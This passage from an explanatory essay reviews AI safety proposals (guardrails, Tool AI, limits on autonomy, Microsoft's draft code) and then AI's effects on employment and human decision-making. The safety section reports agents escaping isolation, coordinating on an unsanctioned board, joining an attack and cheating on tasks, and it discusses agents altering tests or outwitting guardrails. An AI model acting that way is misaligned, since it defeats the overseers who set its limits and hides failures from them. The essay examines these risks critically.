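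People can also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing it. This is Tallinn's master loop, run by a person or a few lines of code. Bengio and his colleagues accept that this could happen. They have no purely technical solution, and look to guardrails, security and laws to prevent it. Honest training gives the system no reason to manipulate its users, but a company could still use its honest predictions of what will persuade them.

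### A guardrail with a veto

Bengio and his colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people.

A guardrail that blocks actions without asking anybody is itself an agent, though a very restricted one. Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs out of a drug at night. The pharmacy's agent proposes three substitutes, the guardrail blocks two, and the patient gets the third. The guardrail had a large part in choosing that drug, though it didn't propose it. If it blocks all three, the patient goes without, which may be worse than getting one of them.

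The 2026 design partly deals with this by comparing the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. If going without the drug is more dangerous than taking it, the guardrail lets the answer through. But this comparison can have strange results. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the odds. An answer that raises the risk of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent multiplies the odds by about ten, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 19 to 20 per cent multiplies the odds by only 1.07, so it gets through, although it adds slightly more risk in absolute terms. People have to decide whether the relative or the absolute increase matters more, and they do so when they choose the formula.

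As long as people choose the harms and the limit and can change both, the guardrail is their delegate. They may still find it hard to judge whether its vetoes are right. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, because a more capable agent could get around it. The staff who supervise the guardrail would then face Bainbridge's problem of checking a machine that makes better decisions than they do.

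### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, but not all three. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* calls any AI that doesn't combine all three "Tool AI". Aguirre's use of the term is broader than Karnofsky's, since it includes a bot that bids in auctions by itself. He doesn't claim that such tools are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

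Some current systems are easier to sort than others.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | Far above human in its one task |
| Driverless car | High during a journey | Low, but rare events call for broad knowledge | Roughly comparable to a human driver |
| Language-model agent | High, for hours or days | High | Above most people at some tasks and below them at others |

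AlphaFold fits the scheme best. A biologist gives it a protein's sequence, gets back a predicted shape and decides how to use the prediction. According to Aguirre, training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so a limit on computing power wouldn't affect it. He thinks tools like this could give people most of what they want from AI, since medicine already has plenty of researchers who would use them.

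The driverless car also falls outside the overlap, but less clearly. Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough, even though driving sounds like a narrow task. It may have to understand a police officer's gestures, or expect a child to follow a ball into the road. A manufacturer might handle these cases by putting a general model in the car. The car would then be autonomous and more general than its job suggests, and whether it remained a tool would depend mainly on the limits of its task and controls.

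Language-model agents are the hardest to classify, because their autonomy depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. Aguirre acknowledges this difficulty and warns that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or training question-answering systems to avoid questions about what to do.

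He also relies on limits to computing power, which make more sense given that anybody can add autonomy to a model later. A regulator can't easily control what every customer connects to a model, but it might control how much computation goes into training one. It would need to adjust the limit regularly. If the computation needed to train an equally good model fell by two-thirds every year, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to have the same effect.

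For systems with some autonomy, Aguirre wants the kind of guarantees used in other safety-critical fields, with a numerical estimate of how likely a failure is and a reason to believe it. The reason could be a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can always switch it off. Engineers can prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do so for much longer ones. But as Wiener saw, people may not know when to switch a system off, even if a proof shows that they can.

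Aguirre also argues that people can wait for the benefits only AGI could provide until it is safe. They would still get nearly all of them later, whereas a disaster might be permanent. He admits that waiting would delay some cures. Patients who die in the meantime would never benefit, so the argument is strongest for future generations and for people who expect to be alive at the end of the wait.

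### Stopping short of full autonomy

In February 2025 Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, made a narrower proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The paper ranks systems by how much control the model has over what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which functions to run, and then whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper argues that the risks to people increase as they give up more control, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

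People who proposed AI that does not act on its own drew a lesson from 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the warning with other sources and found that it was false. A system with full authority to respond might have done so before anyone made that check.

Mitchell and her colleagues were concerned about agents that run code beyond limits people have set in advance. Coding agents, which include some of the most popular AI products of 2026, now routinely write and run new code, but that alone does not make them fully autonomous in the paper's sense. A coding agent that works on a copy of a program, and whose changes a developer reviews, could still be acceptable.

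That answer depends on agents staying within their limits. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In a September post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described recent cases of agents escaping containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified. An agent's place on Mitchell's scale therefore depends on what it manages to do as well as what its designers meant to allow. These cases support her group's view that more autonomy brings more risk. They also suggest that a rule against full autonomy would need tests of whether an agent stays within its limits when it has a reason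 to cross them.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's proposal accepts that its models will act and focuses on who makes the final decisions. On 14 September 2026, the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and opened a public consultation, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models in an interview reported in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

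THE Journal, a trade publication, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under the draft, a coding agent that can make a program pass its tests only by changing a file it may not edit should stop and report that it failed. An agent that prioritized finishing might look for a way to change the file anyway, or alter the tests.

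This ranking covers what a model should do when a task conflicts with its limits. It doesn't solve the problem in Wiener's bottle factory, where the owner asks for the wrong thing and no limit stops the machine from doing it. The ranking may also annoy customers, who will sometimes get a report of failure when a rival's model would have completed the task. Microsoft might reply that customers can safely give more work to an agent that respects its limits, much as an employer trusts an employee who asks before using the company's money.

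A more basic objection is that a written ranking doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Microsoft published the draft before using it in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, no one can observe whether the ranking works in a trained model. The draft does give outside testers something definite to check, such as whether a model stops when it could reach its goal by breaking a rule.

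The code also binds only Microsoft's own models, not the models from other developers that Microsoft hosts, as *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out. A business that rents a model through Microsoft would therefore have to find out who developed it before relying on the code.

### Competition and time

All four proposals would require developers to give something up, and some will probably refuse if Gwern is right that agents outperform tools. Bengio and his colleagues agree that companies and countries are racing to build agents, and they think only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope Scientist AI will make coordination easier, because governments would lose less by restricting agents if they could get many of the same benefits from something safer.

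The guardrail has better commercial prospects than the predictor alone, because a company could add it to an agent and still sell the agent. The guardrail also works at machine speed, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a person. But if the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent, it could need as much computing power, and checking every action might then double the cost. A company could save money by checking only the riskier actions, but it would need a way to identify them. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions of its design, which is probably sensible given the demand, though its safety argument for the predictor doesn't extend to them.

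Developers may also have made AI too capable and independent for some of the proposals to work as planned. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that tools were probably manageable, at least if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. He could also say then that most AI systems didn't make important decisions for people. The agents of late 2026 are much more capable and independent, and neither condition describes them. By September 2026, Bengio was telling the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and bills in the US Congress to restrict AI had not become law.

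Bengio and his colleagues aim to train Scientist AI from scratch in the long term. In case time is short, they also proposed making a guardrail by adapting an existing advanced model to generate explanations and estimate risks. This guardrail would be ready sooner, but its assurances would be weaker because the existing model would already have learned to imitate people and seek approval, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

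Guardrails and codes of conduct can still be useful after agents have spread, because companies can apply them to their next models. Aguirre's limits depend much more on timing. Once a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to download, other people can remove its safety measures and connect it to whatever they like, and a later limit on training won't remove the model from circulation.

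## Whether AI complements workers or replaces them

Keeping AI from acting on its own would not protect everyone's job, since a system that only gives advice can still replace a human adviser. To find out whether a machine helps or replaces workers, economists look at demand for the workers' labour. Two goods are complements, like printers and ink, if a fall in the price of one makes buyers want more of the other. They are substitutes, like email and stamps, if it makes buyers want less of the other. AI complements a group of workers if employers want to hire more of them, or pay them more, as AI gets cheaper or better, and it is a substitute if employers want fewer of them or will only pay them less.

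Augmentation describes who takes part in a task, so software can augment workers without complementing them. Suppose software lets every translator in a city do twice as many pages a day, and the price of a page falls. If customers then order three times as many pages, agencies need 50 per cent more translators. If customers order only 20 per cent more, agencies need 40 per cent fewer. The software augments the translators who use it in both cases, but it complements translators as a group only in the first. Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) gives an example of the first case from aviation. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

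### Tasks lost and tasks gained

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 through ten tasks that each earn an equal share of the income. People do eight of the tasks and earn 80.

| | Output | Tasks people do | Labour's share | Total wages |
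|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80 |
| Machines take two tasks | 110 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 66 |
| Two new tasks appear | 120 | 8 of 12 | 67% | 80 |

If machines take over two of the people's tasks and output stays the same, wages fall to 60. This is the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs and raises output, which is the productivity effect. Here it brings wages back up only to 66, so workers are still worse off even though the economy is richer. Output would have to grow by a third, to about 133, for wages to return to 80. A machine that does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person can therefore be worse for workers than one that does it far more cheaply, because it displaces them without raising productivity much.

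In the last row, people find two new tasks that they do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In their model, automation always lowers labour's share of income and may lower or raise demand for labour, while new tasks raise both. They attribute slower US employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

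The model doesn't guarantee that people will be better than machines at the new tasks. People usually were better in the past, when a machine built for one job was useless for the next, but a general AI system might learn a new task as soon as a person does.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks researchers have made a bad outcome more likely by following Turing in trying to build machines that imitate people. He argues that a worker who knows something a business needs can bargain for more money and a say in how the business runs, because the knowledge leaves when the worker does. Once that knowledge is in a machine, a company can own, copy and sell it.

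If a government taxed the owners of the machines and shared out the proceeds, the people receiving the money would depend on those who controlled the technology. They would be in a weak position if the payments shrank, because nobody would need their work. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, in which people who have lost their economic power also lack the political power to win it back. He compares it to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but this mostly didn't happen.

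He also thinks imitation wastes much of what machines could do. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their time, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots, tunics and leisure, and machines to bleed the sick. They would still have had nothing close to modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since has come from new goods and services.

Brynjolfsson thinks firms automate anyway because several groups have reasons to prefer it. Researchers like to copy a human ability because people have already shown that the task is possible. Managers can replace a worker with a machine without reorganising the business, and can easily measure the saving. Tax law also favours machines. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson would even out the taxes and subsidise training, but does not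 want to slow the technology down.

The argument about bargaining power is strong, but it has little to do with whether machines resemble people. Machines replaced human computers because they were much faster, even though they were nothing like people. A worker's bargaining position depends on whether something else can supply what the customer pays for, however it does so. The Greek example also assumes that machines can only do existing work. If AI can help invent new goods and then produce them, society could get the benefits Brynjolfsson hopes for while workers still lost their bargaining power.

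### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

Other economists think automating part of a job often makes the rest of it worth more. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the quality of the result depends on every task going well. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a solicitor divides an eight-hour day between drafting documents and advising clients. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the service is the product of the two qualities, so an even split gives 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine drafts with a quality of 4, she can spend the whole day advising, and the value rises to 4 × 8 = 32. Even a machine that drafts worse than she does, with a quality of 3, raises it to 3 × 8 = 24. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation,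 and that forecasts which add up the tasks a machine can do will overstate job losses when tasks multiply each other's value in this way.

The solicitor's position is less secure if the machine can also advise clients.

| Machine's quality at each task | Machine drafts, solicitor advises | Machine does both | What the solicitor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
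| 8 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

The service improves with each row of the table, but the solicitor's contribution rises for a while and then disappears. That contribution would have kept rising if the machine had been unable to advise at all. The hopeful conclusion therefore depends on people keeping at least one essential task that machines do badly. Gans concedes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once a firm could plausibly automate the whole job.

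Gans was responding to Dario Amodei, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. A lawyer who spends the whole day on that 10 per cent can handle ten times as many cases. Some lawyers will then have nothing to do, unless clients bring ten times as many cases or lawyers use the extra time to do better work on each one.

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation changes the expertise a job requires. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining job is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay may rise while employment falls. If software does the hardest part instead, more people can do the job, and pay may fall while employment rises. A single verdict on whether AI is "good for accountants" can therefore hide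 opposite effects on pay and employment.

### Teams of people and machines

Chess once seemed to show that people would always have something to add to a computer's work. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match of "advanced chess", in which each man could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than skill at chess.

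This stopped being much of an advantage as the programs improved. Today a person who overrules a top chess program is usually making a mistake. In elite correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly every game ends in a draw. Professional players still make a living mainly because audiences want to watch people play. That kind of demand also protects singers and footballers, but it probably doesn't protect many accountants.

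In 1962, Engelbart hoped to compare how well people performed with different combinations of equipment and methods, and researchers have since run many experiments of this general kind. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

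When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI. Results were also better for creating things, such as text, than for choosing between options, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

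An employer often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better, so expecting the pair to beat the better of the two is a demanding standard. Most of the experiments also tested older AI, but later studies show some of the same problems. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), fifty doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI.

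*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a study of 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI developed product ideas about as well as two people without it. This is good evidence that AI augments workers, but a manager could also take it as a reason to employ one person instead of two.

### How people use Claude

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use its model Claude, based on automated analysis of conversations. The index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only gives feedback on the result ("make it more casual"). It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works on something with Claude over several rounds, asks it to check their work, or uses it to learn.

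Augmentation and automation are close to even in chat, with augmentation making up 53 per cent of conversations in February 2026, up from 52 per cent the previous November, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. But Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving from chat to software that companies and programmers connect to Claude, where people are much less involved. The split in chat may be steady partly because the most automated work is going elsewhere.

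For its June report, the latest in the series, Anthropic (2026) also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale of 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, another of its products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

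These categories describe conversations and are weak evidence about demand for labour. A translator who has Claude produce a first draft and then improves it may count as automating, even though she is getting more done. If a shop owner learns from Claude how to write a lease instead of hiring a solicitor, that counts as augmenting, even though the solicitor loses work. Anthropic also sees only its own customers, and it can't see what they do with the results or how they use rival products.

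In the June report's survey of about 9,700 users, those who automated more were more optimistic about their own pay and job security. But around 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women. People who like AI may also be more willing both to delegate to it and to answer a survey about it. Even among these respondents, more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60 per cent.

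### Employment of young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 in a revision of the paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, and they grouped occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

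Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment across the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth, so there was no sign of AI causing mass unemployment.

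The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks. Where they mostly used it to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

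On the simpler measure that the researchers now prefer, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent. The earlier figures of 13 and 16 per cent reported in newspapers came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19 per cent.

Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues in reply that interest rates poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The August revision adds that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked and remains when technology firms are excluded. But exposed and unexposed occupations had started to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, controlling for education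 shrinks the gap, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

Employers who use AI heavily describe something similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who reported few layoffs but less hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's own technical hiring, while hiring managers put more weight on judgement and independence. Anthropic sells the technology and its customers chose to buy it, so these firms are not typical, but they have less reason than most to exaggerate the harm to young workers.

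If AI is replacing beginners while complementing experienced staff, firms may save money now but run short of experienced people later, because fewer beginners will have gained experience. No single firm has much reason to prevent this by training beginners, because competitors can hire them once they are trained.

### Code written and software shipped

AI has raised output the most in programming, and two large studies show how much of the extra work reaches customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

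Some of that growth would have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with co-workers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46 per cent. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain gains, of roughly 14 and 18 per cent, though they probably understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

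Reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

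*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With autocomplete, developers made 40 per cent more commits (saved changes to the code). Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

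Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. If human effort becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to AI's output, firms shift the ratio between them by only about 2.5 per cent, because they can't easily do without either. A simplified version of their model, with one stage of machine work (*M*) and one of human work (*H*) that start out equally important, gives:

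output = (½*M*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−⅓)

If human work and machine work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling only the machine work raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 per cent. Somebody still has to decide what the software should do, check it and persuade people to use it.

This makes the people who do the later work complements to AI, which seems good for them. But a bottleneck is also what a firm most wants to remove, and the company that He and colleagues studied responded to its shortage of reviewers partly by having AI do the reviewing. The GitHub figures mostly cover public code and describe how people and AI worked together up to 2026. If AI becomes good enough at reviewing and planning, the elasticity will probably rise.

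### Whether design can change the outcome

Designers have some influence over how much people delegate. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used the same mid-sized model, people gave it more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat, so the product seems to matter as well as the model. Employers can also choose how to use AI. The companies Anthropic interviewed often got the most value by reorganising jobs around it, which takes more thought than replacing one worker at a time.

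A design that makes some people more capable can still put others out of work. Brynjolfsson praises Amazon for reinventing the bookshop instead of merely replacing cashiers with robots. Customers got a far larger selection and reviews from other readers, but many booksellers lost their shops.

Policy can most affect whether firms use people or machines when the two cost about the same. Suppose a person does a job for $100 in wages and a machine does it for $105. A US employer also pays payroll tax of 7.65 per cent on the wages, which raises the person's cost to $107.65, so the firm buys the machine even though the machine uses more resources. Without the tax, the firm would hire the person. If the machine cost $20, the firm would buy it with or without the tax, and a firm that kept the person out of loyalty would have to charge more than its competitors.

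Cost and competition will therefore probably decide most cases where AI becomes much cheaper than a person and customers don't care who did the work. Design and tax policy can still affect the closer cases, and how quickly the others change. Some customers do care, such as chess audiences. A hospital or a court may also want a person to make a decision that a machine could make as well for less, but it would need a reason other than productivity.

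## Whether people should keep the decisions

Apart from productivity, the reasons for leaving a decision to people mostly concern judgement and authority. People could lose both to AI in three ways. Individuals may come to depend on a system so heavily that they can't manage without it. Governments and companies may stop needing people and gradually stop serving them. And people may deliberately give AI lasting authority because they expect it to decide better than they would. Weizenbaum feared that people would give up their judgement willingly, but he had only anecdotes as evidence, and researchers have since begun to collect data.

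### Doctors who search with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyze the same video and mark anything suspicious. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth.

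In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues examined this rate at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, they compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). When the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11 to 47 per cent.

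However, nobody assigned the patients at random. Once doctors had the software, they may have used it mainly for the patients they thought most likely to have growths. The remaining patients would then have had fewer growths to find, so the rate without AI would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. A seasonal change in who came for the procedure could have had the same effect. The review's search found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skills after using AI.

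A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors get the software and then lose it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
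|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started, so the doctors apparently didn't lose skill or learn much.

The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors ran from 24 per cent lower odds to 12 per cent higher, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill. Those doctors had also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

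Even if the Polish doctors did get worse, they still decided what to remove and could still switch the software off. But switching it off would have harmed their patients more than before. A hospital in that position can still stop using the software but is less willing to, for example when the supplier doubles the price.

### People who ask Claude what to do

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of dependence in decisions about people's own lives. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to form true beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values,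 so someone who navigates by GPS and forgets how to use the stars is no less empowered.

One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could mislead the person into thinking the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express their view, and they might be too busy to notice.

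An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to cause these harms. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Even a low rate can affect many people. If one in 2,000 conversations had severe potential for harm, a service handling 100 million a day would have 50,000 of them daily.

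Sharma and colleagues found that some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. These users then came straight back to ask what to say next. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things such as "it wasn't me".

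Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to others. Developers use people's ratings in training, so they may be rewarding the model for taking over decisions. Sharma and colleagues allow for another explanation, that many people want to defer to somebody. Deferring isn't always bad, as when a frightened patient asks a doctor to choose.

The study mostly measured potential harm, since a conversation rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards. A shy man who gets help with a message may be saying what he always wanted to say. People have long taken this kind of advice from friends, horoscopes and newspaper columns, so it would help to know how often those mislead them. The problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback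 on, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed over that period.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Someone who relies too much on a chatbot can stop using it, but a change in what governments and companies need from people would be harder to reverse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described the danger of such a change in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and two of them later worked on the Claude study.

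The argument has two premises. The first is that institutions serve people partly because of explicit protections, such as elections and consumers' freedom to shop elsewhere, and partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. The second premise is that AI will become able to replace people in most of these roles, and that competition will push institutions to make the switch. Institutions will then depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. The explicit protections may weaken too, because people often won and kept the vote through their ability to strike, refuse to pay taxes or refuse to fight.

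Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that stops half of all paid work costs it 40 per cent of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If machines later do most of the work and wage taxes supply only 10 per cent of revenue, the same strike costs 5 per cent, and the government can wait until the strikers give up.

Leaders depend on people's consent as well as their labour. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Leaders with obedient machines would not have needed those soldiers' consent.

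Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap makes a similar argument about workers' bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to the state and to culture, and argue that losses in one area would cause losses in the others. For instance, companies that run mostly on AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could make it easier to run companies without people. This could happen even if no AI system rebelled and nobody wanted the result.

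Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose one newspaper lets AI choose the angle of each story and publishes ten times as much as a rival whose reporters choose for themselves. If the first paper drives the second out of business, reporters will still write the news, but their judgement will have less influence on it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects that displacement has been much slower than this kind of argument suggests. He takes the danger seriously and condemns what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. But in a Harvard lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people who held this view five or ten years ago would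 have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment.

His point is a good reason to distrust confidently predicted dates, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. In chess, people with computers played better than computers alone for some years, but that advantage largely disappeared. Ball conceded that if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people, many of the principles of liberal society may have to be abandoned.

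Another objection is that institutions will go on needing people. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". The objection seems plausible for some offices. A benefits office depends on claimants who tell it the truth and on local staff who know when a rule produces absurd results. But an office can need a few people for such work without needing most of the population, and ordinary citizens had influence because institutions needed large numbers of them.

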